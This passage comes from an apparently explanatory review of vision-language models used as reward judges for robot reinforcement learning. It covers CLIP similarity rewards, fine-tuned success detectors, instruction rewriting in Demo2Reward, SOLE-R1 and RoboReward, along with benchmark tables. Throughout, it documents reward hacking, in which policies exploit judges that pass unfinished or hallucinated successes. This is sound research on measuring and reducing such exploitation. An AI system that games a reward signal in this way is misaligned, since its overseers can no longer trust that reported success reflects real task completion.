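where sim is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over a fixed set of goals, and a smaller τ makes small differences count for more. The reward was 1 if p exceeded a threshold β, which also ended the episode, and 0 otherwise. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its goal and 0.25 with two others, p is 0.99 for τ = 0.01 but only 0.45 for τ = 0.1.

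This comparison is better at ruling out a different goal than at ruling out a near miss. An image of a gripper touching a mug may fit "lift the mug" better than any goal that involves a book, even though the mug is still on the table.

Baumli and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the reward in two environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home, the policy had to find an object, lift it, or place it near another one. In AndroidEnv, it had to open apps on an emulated phone, first from a set of ten common apps and then from a larger set with fifty lesser-known ones. The policy started from random behaviour and trained only on rewards from CLIP. The researchers recorded the true reward separately.

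The first test measured the accuracy of CLIP models of different sizes on a fixed collection of Playhouse episodes. *Precision* is the share of the model's passes that are real successes, and *recall* is the true positive rate. Raising the threshold β usually increases precision and lowers recall. As the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they achieved better combinations of the two. Policies trained with the more accurate models also earned more true reward on goals held out from training.

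Wording also mattered. On the phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues suggest that a description of the finished state suits CLIP better than a command because captions in its training data tend to describe what a picture contains.

Their main finding was that the true reward rose along with CLIP's reward in both environments. A systematic gap remained between the two, which they attributed to CLIP's inaccuracy. They observed no reward hacking "within the training budget", meaning that the true reward never fell while CLIP's kept rising.

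### What the training budget left open

In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, the proxy and the true reward also rose together at first. A run that stops before the true reward peaks therefore can't show whether a peak was coming. Rocamonde and colleagues left it to future work to find out how their reward would hold up under stronger optimisation.

When the reward is pass or fail, looking for a drop in true reward can also miss reward hacking, because under the exponential tilt true success levels off instead of dropping. One would expect a lasting gap between the judging model's reward and the true reward, but a few harmless errors could equally cause such a gap.

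A year later, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found clear cases of reward hacking with similarity rewards. They fine-tuned CLIP and a video version of it on expert play, then used the similarity between a policy's behaviour and written instructions as an extra reward in three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the policy had to fetch a key and leave the room, the policy collected the extra reward across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. In all three games, policies with the extra reward scored lower than policies trained only on the game's own rare rewards. In Minigrid, a navigation game, they scored 12.4 and 19.4, depending on the reward model, compared with 24.9 without the extra reward.

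The similarity stayed high when Huang and colleagues played an episode backwards, added "do not" to an instruction or swapped the order of two tasks. In *FoMo rewards*, Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) trace this weakness to how CLIP-style models learn. These models recognise a person and a hat in a picture but often miss that the person is wearing the hat. The humanoid may have failed at crossed arms and hands on hips because those poses also depend on how parts relate to each other.

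Huang and colleagues chose long tasks with rare rewards and say that this may exaggerate the harm. Minigrid's abstract shapes also look very different from the photographs that CLIP learned from. The humanoid's five successes involved single poses in fairly realistic images, so the Minigrid results don't contradict them.

Results on robot tasks have stayed uneven. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained three policies per task with CLIP similarity as a baseline reward. The policies always succeeded at straightening a rope and at a simple form of soccer, but they opened a drawer in only 33% of tests and never managed to move a glass of water. When CLIP was used to pick the better of two images from the drawer task, it was right 7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It was right only 56% of the time on soccer, where training succeeded, so its accuracy on pairs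 of images was a poor guide to how training would turn out.

### Asking whether the task succeeded

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, had already tried a different approach that kept human labels. They asked Flamingo, a VLM that writes text, questions about short video clips, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Without further training, its answers were close to chance. They then fine-tuned a version with 3 billion parameters on clips in which people had marked the moment of success.

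Du and colleagues compared this model with detectors that other teams had built specially for each setting. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, where guessing scores 50%. In a simulated playroom, they tested on new episodes, new policies and new tasks. In tests with a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears, they changed the camera or added objects to the scene.

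| Test | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Specialised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Playroom, new episodes | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Playroom, new policies | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Playroom, new tasks | 59.3% | 49.9% |
| Large gear inserted, usual camera | 95.0% | 99.1% |
| Large gear inserted, different camera | 89.7% | 50.9% |
| Large gear inserted, extra objects | 90.6% | 71.8% |

Flamingo handled changes in the scene much better than the specialised detectors did. The detectors did better under the usual conditions, although the robot test set for those conditions consisted mostly of episodes from training. On new playroom tasks, even Flamingo's balanced accuracy was only 59.3%, which means that it passed real successes only about 19 percentage points more often than failures. On everyday videos from wearable cameras, its accuracy fell from 99% on the training clips to 62% on new ones.

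Flamingo performed well in the test with new policies, which comes closest to the conditions of reinforcement learning. But none of those policies had trained against Flamingo's judgements, so training had not pushed them to exploit its mistakes. Du and colleagues did train robot policies to imitate only the demonstrations that Flamingo judged successful, and those policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of attempts. This filtering uses Flamingo's judgements only once, on attempts by people. Du and colleagues wanted a thorough study of the detector's false positives and false negatives before anyone used it as a reward.

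### Predicted rewards against a known formula

Fine-tuning has since become common for similarity models too. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, on three simulated robot tasks. Without fine-tuning, it ranked 47% of image pairs in the order of their true reward, slightly worse than guessing. After fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of other tasks to score later images above earlier ones, it ranked 69% correctly.

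Later images are not always better, though. An expert may first move the robot's arm away from a drawer to close it, and a model trained on the order of the images would reward moving away. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, avoided this by learning from the reward formulas of 24 simulated tasks, which compute progress from the exact positions of the robot and the objects. They trained a small network, on top of a fixed image model and a fixed text model, to predict from two camera images which situation the formula scores higher. The data included random behaviour as well as expert demonstrations, since a new policy behaves almost randomly.

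Because the formula gives the true reward for every image, Krack and colleagues could measure the network's errors. On the training tasks, the network ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell for larger differences, partly because an object that has just slipped from the gripper looks almost the same as one still held. On closing a drawer, a task left out of training, accuracy was 51%, compared with 93% on the training tasks. Krack and colleagues attribute most of this drop to that task's formula, which gives almost no credit for partial progress. The predicted order was considerably better within expert demonstrations.

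They also limited what the predictions could do during training. The main reward was the simulator's own signal of success. To this they added, at each step from situation s to situation s′, the term

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ is the network's score and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted terms add up to γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀), because every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A policy that moves into an overrated position therefore gains reward on the way in and loses it again on the way out. The policy has no influence on the first score, and standard versions of the method set the last one to zero. The added term can then speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Strictly, this guarantee requires φ to depend on the full situation, and a camera may miss part of it.

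With this reward, policies learned most of the eight tasks that Krack and colleagues tried, including several that policies trained on the success signal alone did not learn. The method still needs that signal, which a physical robot usually lacks. Groups that used a general VLM to judge success instead soon saw policies exploit its mistakes.

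## General vision-language models judging robot success

Gumbsch and colleagues used a general VLM to judge the simulated arm that never assembled its nut, even as its reward kept rising. The VLM was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they did not train further. Its prompt contained frames from the episode and described the task as "Pick up a nut and place it onto a peg". The model had to answer 1 if the robot had completed the task and 0 otherwise, and that answer was the reward.

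In this experiment they asked for a verdict at every time step, so the policy could earn reward repeatedly by staying in a position that the judge counted as success. They chose this setup to make the effect easy to see, and it would be too slow for a real robot. In their other experiments the judge graded each episode once, at the end, which prevents repeated reward. The judge still tended to pass attempts too early, for example while the robot was lifting an object that it had not yet put anywhere.

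### Passing unfinished work

To count these mistakes, Gumbsch and colleagues took three successful demonstrations of each task and made clips of the first frame, the first two frames, and so on up to the whole episode. Each clip had a label for whether the task was complete in its last frame. The table gives the share of clips the judge passed before and after the researchers rewrote its instructions.

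| Task | Complete, before | Incomplete, before | Complete, after | Incomplete, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a can in a container | 100% | 26.1% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 0% |

With the original instruction for the can, the judge never missed a completed task. But if only 50 of 1,000 clips showed a completed task, the judge would pass all 50 along with 248 of the other 950, so about 17% of its passes would be correct.

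That figure is only a rough guide to what happens in training. All the incomplete clips come from attempts that went on to succeed, and neighbouring clips differ by a single frame. A learning policy also drops cans or misses them, and the judge may reject those failures more reliably than it rejects a can on its way to the container. But if the judge counts a can held in mid-air as a success, training will produce more episodes that end that way.

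In the nut-on-peg task, the judge rejected 94.7% of the incomplete clips and an even higher share of the complete ones. If 5% of clips showed a completed task, only 0.6% of the judge's passes would be correct, which is worse than rewarding clips at random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a theoretical model by Rad and colleagues in which wrong behaviour spreads whenever the true positive rate is lower than the false positive rate, and dies out when it is higher. Here it was 4.7 percentage points lower, which fits the arm's complete failure. A higher true positive rate doesn't guarantee safety, though, as the hovering gripper showed.

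### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Gumbsch and colleagues left the judge's network unchanged and searched for a better description of the task. Their method, Demo2Reward, uses a second VLM to write the descriptions. At each step, this second model receives the current description, its error rates, one demonstration with correct labels and five clips that the judge got wrong. It writes a few sentences about what may have caused the mistakes and proposes a new description. The judge then grades all the clips again, and the new description replaces the old one if it scores higher. The search ends after 100 steps, and the description stays fixed while the policy trains.

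The score is the true negative rate plus 0.01 times the true positive rate, so rejecting every clip scores 1.00. An instruction that leads the model to pass a share t of the complete clips scores higher only if the model passes less than 0.01·t of the incomplete ones. Passing half of the complete clips and 1% of the incomplete ones scores 0.995, so the search would discard that instruction and keep the one that rejects everything. A search that reaches a reject-everything instruction seldom leaves it, because it keeps no intermediate improvements and so has to find an instruction with almost no false positives in one step.

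This is why they repeated the search for each task, five times with an 8-billion-parameter writer and five times with a 32-billion-parameter one. The stick task shows that escape is possible. Its original instruction made the judge reject every clip, but the search still found an instruction that led the judge to pass 41.3% of the complete clips and none of the others.

The score penalizes false positives more than missed successes because they usually do more harm. Huang and colleagues had found the same in their experiments with games. They proposed giving a reward only once per episode, and only when the similarity exceeds a high threshold.

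Missed successes also did less harm here because the policies did not have to discover the task from scratch. One training method started with a policy that imitated the demonstrations, and the other drew half of every training batch from them. Without the demonstrations, the new instruction for the square nut might have been unusable. If a policy succeeded in 5% of episodes and the judge passed 6.7% of those successes, the policy would receive about one reward in 300 episodes.

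The zeros in the table should be read with some caution, because they come from the same clips that the search used to choose the instructions. With the new instruction for the can, a 5% false positive rate on the policy's own failures would make most rewards wrong again if the policy succeeded 5% of the time, since only 42% of the passes would be correct.

The new instruction for the can requires it to be inside a compartment, with the gripper motionless and no longer touching it, so a can in mid-air does not count as a success. Other instructions make less sense to a person. One calls a blue stick red, and another requires a green dot near the spout of a coffee machine. An alternative instruction for closing a box also requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which is not part of the task. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such descriptions match how the VLM represents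 the images. Policies trained with the alternative instructions reached similar success rates, but an instruction that depends on a coloured dot in three videos may fail when the camera or lighting changes. Gumbsch and colleagues list this kind of overfitting as a limitation.

### Training with the new instructions

On four simulated tasks in the MetaWorld benchmark, with ten training runs each, the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the originals. The tasks were hard even with the true reward, so success rates peaked at about 60% to 80%. For the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the judge's rewards worked almost as well as the true reward. The rewritten instructions also helped on the can and square nut tasks, which are in another simulator.

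Simpler changes to the judge did not help. On two of the tasks, pushing the mug and closing a box, Gumbsch and colleagues tried a judge with 32 billion parameters, a written explanation before each verdict, an example video in the prompt, and the full video instead of five frames. The larger judge was no better or slightly worse, and the other three changes lowered the policy's success rate. The researchers suspect that the longer prompts made the judgement harder.

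They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot. They collected 20 demonstrations and used ten to rewrite the instruction. After about 100 episodes, the policy trained with the new instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the policy trained with the original one, averaged over three training runs. It did about as well as a policy trained on a hand-written success check. That check was also a proxy. It tested whether the gripper was within a few centimetres of a target position, so it could have counted a success after the robot had dropped the lid.

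### Forty tasks from random behaviour

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies without demonstrations, starting from random actions and using a model's judgement as the only reward. They compared several reward models on 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or picking up a can, in four simulators and on a real arm.

Each model received camera images and the goal in words, and estimated the robot's progress as a percentage. The reward at each time step was that estimate, limited to a fixed range and rescaled. A policy could therefore earn reward for partly completing the task, but also for reaching a position that only looked like partial completion.

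SOLE-R1 is a reward model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on 1.2 million examples from 41,000 robot videos and on more general spatial and temporal data. It describes what has changed since the previous step, then estimates progress as a number from −100 to 100. It learned first from written examples and then through reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrank exponentially as its estimate moved away from the correct progress.

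Policies trained with SOLE-R1 as the reward model succeeded in at least half of their test episodes on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Policies trained with specialised robot reward models that give a score without written reasoning almost never succeeded outside MetaWorld. One of these models was RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues had trained on scored robot episodes. A test episode counted as successful if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it lifted a can and then dropped it.

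### Perceived and true success

A policy can fail because it has learned to exploit the reward or because it has learned nothing from the reward. To tell these apart, Schroeder and colleagues compared two numbers for each task. *Perceived success* is the highest progress the reward model predicts in an episode, averaged over episodes. *True success* is the highest true reward in an episode, averaged the same way. They treat high perceived success with low true success as reward hacking. If both are low, they call the failure signal-limited, because the reward was too flat or noisy to guide the policy.

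Rewards from GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly led to reward hacking. The policies reliably received high progress estimates while true success stayed near zero. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were signal-limited. The robot hovered near an object or repeatedly tapped a handle, and the predicted progress stayed low.

Using the highest prediction makes perceived success sensitive to isolated mistakes. If a model mistakenly reports completion in 5% of frames, it will do so at least once in 64% of episodes with 20 frames, even if the policy has learned nothing from those mistakes. Comparing the average reward early and late in training would be a better test of whether the policy had learned to produce the errors. However, the hand-reviewed rollouts support the distinction, because the models made different kinds of errors.

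### What the models got wrong

Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 rollouts across the methods by hand and assigned each failure to one main cause. The share of failures assigned to each cause is approximate because the sample is small and the categories overlap.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
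| Object's state unclear from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Appearance resembled the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Hallucinated success | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Three kinds of error recurred in all the models. One was missing a brief event, such as a latch opening or a finger touching a button. The event may fall between two of the images the model receives, or change only a few pixels. The predicted progress then stays flat despite a real step forward, so the policy gets no credit for the action that achieved it.

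Incomplete views caused another kind of error. In a cluttered scene, one camera may show that the gripper has closed around an object while another shows only the back of the gripper. SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores in such cases. This tendency makes the model harder to exploit, but it also reduces the reward for near misses, which a policy early in training needs to build on.

The models also gave credit for positions that usually go with success, such as a gripper beside a handle or an object lined up with its container. SOLE-R1 typically gave these positions moderate scores without reporting the task as complete. A moderate score can still keep a policy at the handle if pulling it means passing through lower-scoring positions.

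GPT-5 and the Gemini models most often failed by reporting a success that the images contradicted. They interpreted an object hidden behind the gripper as lifted, or a gripper close to an object as holding it. The robot hand in OpenAI's early experiment misled human raters in much the same way. Hallucinated success and resemblance to the goal together account for 56% to 60% of these three models' failures, compared with 24% of SOLE-R1's.

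Careful prompting did not prevent this. Schroeder and colleagues asked Gemini to estimate conservatively when in doubt and warned it that progress could go down as well as up. They also tried different camera views and numbers of images on ten simple tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini did best with only the external camera and the two latest time steps. When given a combined picture from two cameras, the models sometimes described several robots.

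### Why expert videos were not enough

A reward model needs to recognise failure, but most collections of robot videos show people or skilled policies completing a task. Schroeder and colleagues therefore added failures to SOLE-R1's training data. In simulation, they interrupted expert demonstrations with random actions at different points. The robot might miss the object, touch it without gripping it, or lift it and then drop it. Some attempts ended there, while in others the robot recovered and continued towards the goal. The simulator recorded the exact positions of the robot and the objects, so the researchers could calculate the correct progress at every step.

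The SOLE-R1 team could not rerun the real videos with different actions, so they played parts of them backwards and labelled those parts as lost progress. To test whether such reversals were enough, they trained another version of SOLE-R1 on expert videos and reversals, without the interrupted attempts. Policies trained with this version hacked the reward substantially more often.

In expert videos, a gripper that reaches a drawer handle almost always goes on to pull it. Closeness to the handle therefore predicts progress well, and a model can score well on these videos without checking whether the drawer moves. Playing a video backwards reorders the frames but adds none in which the gripper closes beside the handle and pulls nothing. A policy that starts with random actions produces many such near misses, and if the reward model overrates them, training makes them more frequent.

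Leaving out the general training on space and time also increased hacking. Leaving out the written explanations mainly made the reward flatter and noisier, so more failures were signal-limited. In the mug and box experiments, asking for explanations instead lowered the policy's success rate, but Gumbsch and colleagues only asked an existing model to explain itself, whereas SOLE-R1 had learned from explanations that agreed with known progress.

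### Newer models

Schroeder and colleagues were testing their own model, SOLE-R1, and the comparison was not entirely even. SOLE-R1 had learned from robot videos and used two camera views, while GPT-5 and Gemini used one. On the real robot, SOLE-R1 graded every frame, while the two general models graded only half because they were much slower. Each real-robot result comes from a single training run. The finding that general VLMs encouraged reward hacking is better supported than the exact gap in tasks solved, because Gumbsch and colleagues observed the same problem with another model and training method.

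GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, so its results may understate what VLMs can now do. *OSReward* (2026) tested newer VLMs, including GPT-5.5, on the related problem of judging from screenshots whether a program had completed a task on a computer. On one external benchmark, 88% of the judges' errors were false positives. When attempts ran past 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. The judges received only the last five screenshots, which were often not enough to confirm that a long task was complete.

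More computation brought only small improvements. Reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for the weakest judge and 0.4 for the strongest, and increasing the number of screenshots to 16 had no consistent effect. These results come from judging computer screens, and no policy was trained on the verdicts. They suggest that newer judges still tend to err by accepting failures, but they don't show how quickly a robot policy would learn to exploit that tendency.

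### Requiring a more confident yes

When a VLM answers "yes" or "no", it also computes a probability for each word, and a developer can use these probabilities to make the judge stricter. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) passed a rollout only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. *TOPReward* (2026) takes its robot rewards from the probability of the word "True".

Their policy controlled a real robot arm and had already learned from demonstrations of five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, opening a book and drawing a circle. To avoid thousands of real attempts, they trained a video model to predict what the cameras would record after each action, then ran the policy inside it. Each round of training used 50 real attempts per kind of task, which they labelled themselves, and 500 predicted ones. A version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on labels from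 the first round, selected the predicted attempts it classified as successful. The policy then learned to imitate these and the real successes.

They labelled 40 attempts by hand to compare the threshold with a plain yes-or-no answer:

| | Plain answer | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes passed | 15 | 10 |
| Successes rejected | 7 | 12 |
| Failures passed | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |

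The judge was right 25 times with the plain answer and 26 times with the threshold, but the threshold cut the false positive rate from 44% to 11% and raised the share of passes that were real successes from 65% to 83%. It also lowered the true positive rate from 68% to 45%, so at the same rate of success, the policy would need 50% more attempts to collect the same number of accepted successes. The extra attempts matter little inside a video model but a lot on a physical robot. The threshold may also remove some kinds of success more than others. If the judge's confidence is lower for unusual camera views or ways of doing the task, the policy will have fewer of those to imitate.

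Forty attempts are too few to measure the false positive rate precisely. Two errors in 18 failures are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 35%. The threshold also looked better because the policy was already fairly good, succeeding in 22 of the 40 attempts. If the policy had succeeded 5% of the time, with the same error rates, only 18% of the accepted attempts would have been real successes.

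After two rounds, the policy's average success rate rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when it imitated only the successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy with the plain yes-or-no judge, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed to the gain. When they trained the video model only on expert attempts, it showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes. After they added the policy's own attempts to the training data, it did so only once. As with SOLE-R1, examples of real failures reduced the model's bias towards success.

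A threshold helps when the judge gives its false positives a lower probability of "yes" than real successes. It doesn't exclude a failed attempt if the object is hidden and the judge gives a 0.95 probability that it was lifted. The policy in Guo and colleagues' experiment had only two rounds to imitate such mistakes. A policy trained against the judge for thousands of updates would have far more chances to find failures that score above 0.8.

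## RoboReward: training and benchmarking a robot reward model

A stricter prompt or threshold changes how a developer uses a judge's answers, but it doesn't teach the judge to tell a lifted can from a placed one. Lee and colleagues tried to teach that difference with better data, training two reward models, RoboReward 4B and 8B (with 4 and 8 billion parameters), on their collection of scored robot episodes. They also made a benchmark for comparing reward models before anyone trains a robot with them.

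To decide what the reward model should predict, Lee and colleagues ran experiments on three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM to predict success or failure, a continuous progress value, or progress on a scale from 1 to 5, and trained a policy with each type of prediction as the reward. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the success-or-failure predictions worked considerably worse. The researchers chose the five-point scale because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one.

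### Making failures out of successes

Most of their videos come from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Every OXE video they used shows a robot doing what the instruction asked, so the correct score for each is 5. A model trained only on these videos could score them all correctly by always answering 5, without checking where the object ended up or even reading the instruction.

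Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans four new instructions, each closer than the last to what the robot did. A small text model writes them out, and GPT-5 mini checks that the scores fit. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the instruction to place the pepper on a shelf earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, but the instruction to clean the pot earns none. Because the same video gets different scores with different instructions, the reward model has to use both the video and the instruction.

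Clipping shortens the video but leaves the instruction unchanged. If the clip ends while the gripper is still carrying the pepper, the robot has made progress but has not finished the task. Gumbsch and colleagues' judge made its mistakes on moments like this.

The scores depend only on the state at the end of the video:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that helps towards the goal |
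| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Both methods produce examples of failure with little effort, but the robot in the videos is always competent. A relabelled video shows it completing a different task, and a clipped video shows a successful attempt cut short. Neither method adds botched attempts like those that made policies trained with SOLE-R1 less prone to reward hacking. The only failures by real policies in Lee and colleagues' data come from RoboArena, a collection of robot tests in which people scored each attempt. The 7,337 episodes it supplied, out of 45,072 used for training, all came from one type of robot arm.

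### The human check and the ranking

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and none of its task descriptions appear in the training data. One person checked each example by watching the video and reading the instruction, the score and GPT-5 mini's explanation of the score. Lee and colleagues discarded the rejected examples.

This check catches obvious errors, but it is weaker than asking people to score the videos independently, because someone who has just read a plausible explanation may accept a doubtful score. The procedure may also favour GPT-5 mini, which helped create and check the relabelled examples. That model came second among the 22 models, ahead of the full GPT-5. But on RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, it ranked below the much smaller Qwen3-VL 8B.

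The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of seven of the 22 models. A model that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. Four of the 22 models had a higher MAE than that.

| Model | All subsets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
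| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The overall figure weights 23 subsets equally. RoboArena has 35% of the episodes but about 4% of the weight, so the ranking depends mostly on demonstrations and the failures constructed from them.

The error also varies widely between subsets, which the average does not show. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel. On a set of household tasks, its error was 1.200 and Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.100. An engineer with one particular robot would therefore learn little from the overall ranking.

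MAE also treats overrating and underrating alike, and it does not distinguish a few large errors from many small ones. Suppose every attempt deserves a 1. A model has an MAE of 0.5 whether it gives a 5 to one attempt in eight or a 2 to half of them, but the occasional 5 gives a policy a much stronger incentive to exploit the error.

### Newer models and repeated measurements

RoboReward 8B no longer has the lowest error. *FLORA* (2026) reports errors of 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.400 for its own reward model, Flora-Rewarder. Other recent general models still have higher errors than RoboReward 8B, including Kimi K3 (0.682), GPT-5.6 Sol (0.780) and Claude Opus 5 (0.882). A small model trained for this task can therefore still beat most newer general models.

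These comparisons are less exact than they look. *FLORA* took RoboReward's figure from the original publication, and researchers who re-evaluated the model got higher errors. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports 1.11 for RoboReward 8B, which fell to 0.72 with a continuous score instead of a single whole number. *Robo2Process* (2026) gives RoboArena errors of 0.996 for the 8B model and 1.089 for the 4B model, compared with 0.768 and 0.806 in Lee and colleagues' evaluation. Different prompts or choices of frames may explain part of this, but the difference between 0.665 and 1.11 is nearly twice that between first and eleventh place in the original ranking.

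### What the added failures taught

To find out which data mattered, Lee and colleagues trained the 4B model on three versions of the training set. The untrained Qwen3-VL 4B, from which they started, provides a useful comparison:

| Training data | All subsets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| OXE successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
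| The same, plus relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without the added failures, training made the model worse. Outside RoboArena, every video it was trained on had the top score, so it probably learned to score too high. Relabelling returned the error to roughly its original level, and clipping then reduced it well below that.

On RoboArena, though, the added failures made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures are valuable but cover too few robots and scenes, and that the constructed failures add the missing variety. The results could also have a less favourable explanation. Outside RoboArena, the same procedure made the failures for both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned how that procedure constructs failures. Natural failures on other robots would be a better test.

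### From accuracy to trained robots

A benchmark of recorded videos is useful only if a better score leads to a better policy. Lee and colleagues tested this in simulation with several versions of one reward model, one untrained and the others saved at different stages of training. They measured each version's accuracy on held-out episodes, then used that version's rewards to train policies on three tasks. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' final performance, so a linear fit on accuracy accounts for about 69% of the variation in performance.

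They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The starting policy had already learned from demonstrations. Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per episode. A person, RoboReward 8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the reward at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
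|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The policy clearly learned from RoboReward's rewards. How close RoboReward came to the human reward is less certain, because ten successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate from 27% to 73%. Its advantage over Gemini on the monkey task is less likely to be luck, since two equally good policies would differ by that much only about 1% of the time. However, the trials measured finished policies, and training again with the same reward could have produced a better or worse one.

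Gemini's low scores in these trials fit the errors that Lee and colleagues found in its grading. In one episode, the robot missed the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini gave it a 5. In another, the robot opened the drawer, but Gemini gave it a 2. In a third, the robot still seemed to be holding the monkey above the towel when the episode ended, but Gemini gave it a 5.

Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the three videos in detail. It named the objects correctly but made a mistake at the decisive moment in each video. It said the gripper closed around the handle it had missed, stopped describing the successful attempt before the drawer opened, and wrongly said the monkey was on the towel. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. The descriptions contain the same mistakes as the scores, though a description requested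 afterwards may not show how the model arrived at its score.

### How far the correlation reaches

Lee and colleagues conclude that offline accuracy is a meaningful guide to how well a reward will work in training. The simulation supports this for a single model as it improves. But saved versions of one model tend to get better at everything together, so the experiment provides little evidence about two models with the same MAE and different mistakes. If one scored successes too low and the other scored a particular failure too high, the policies trained with them could turn out very differently.

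The robot trials add only one comparison between reward models. RoboReward had a lower error than Gemini and produced the better policy on both tasks, but even a useless benchmark would have a good chance of ranking two models correctly. Including GPT-5 mini would have made the trials more informative, because it had the lowest error of the three on the benchmark videos from the same type of arm (0.530, compared with 0.770 for RoboReward 8B and 1.000 for Gemini).

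The training method also limited how far a policy could exploit the reward. Both experiments used DSRL, which keeps the starting policy's network fixed and learns to choose the random noise that the network turns into actions. The robot therefore mostly selects among movements that the starting policy could already make. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, which started from random actions, policies trained with RoboReward almost never succeeded outside one simulator. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that a reward needs to be more accurate the harder training optimises against it. A single MAE therefore can't mark the point at which a reward model becomes safe to use.

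### Rewarding the wrong object

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found a specific error that RoboReward's average did not show. They trained a robot arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table, also using DSRL, with a starting policy that succeeded 20% of the time. Training with RoboReward 4B raised this to 55%, and training with their own reward model, Robometer, raised it to 85%. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

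Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving the maximum score of 5 when the robot did something unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. In their setup, a 5 also ended the episode, so the policy was rewarded for the wrong action and lost the rest of the attempt, in which it might have reached the bowl. On the longer task, a false 5 could also start the second stage with the corn still outside the pot.

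*TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example of this error. The instruction was to place an onion in a big pot, but the robot moved an egg and left the onion on the table. The correct score was 1, but RoboReward 4B gave 4 and RoboReward 8B gave 5. The two Qwen3-VL models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned to build RoboReward had both given 5 before fine-tuning, so the training hardly changed the score. Yet the instructions for generating the training data list handling a different object as a reason for a score of 1, and relabelling was meant to teach this distinction. The example comes from the developers of a competing model, so it doesn't indicate how common the error is.

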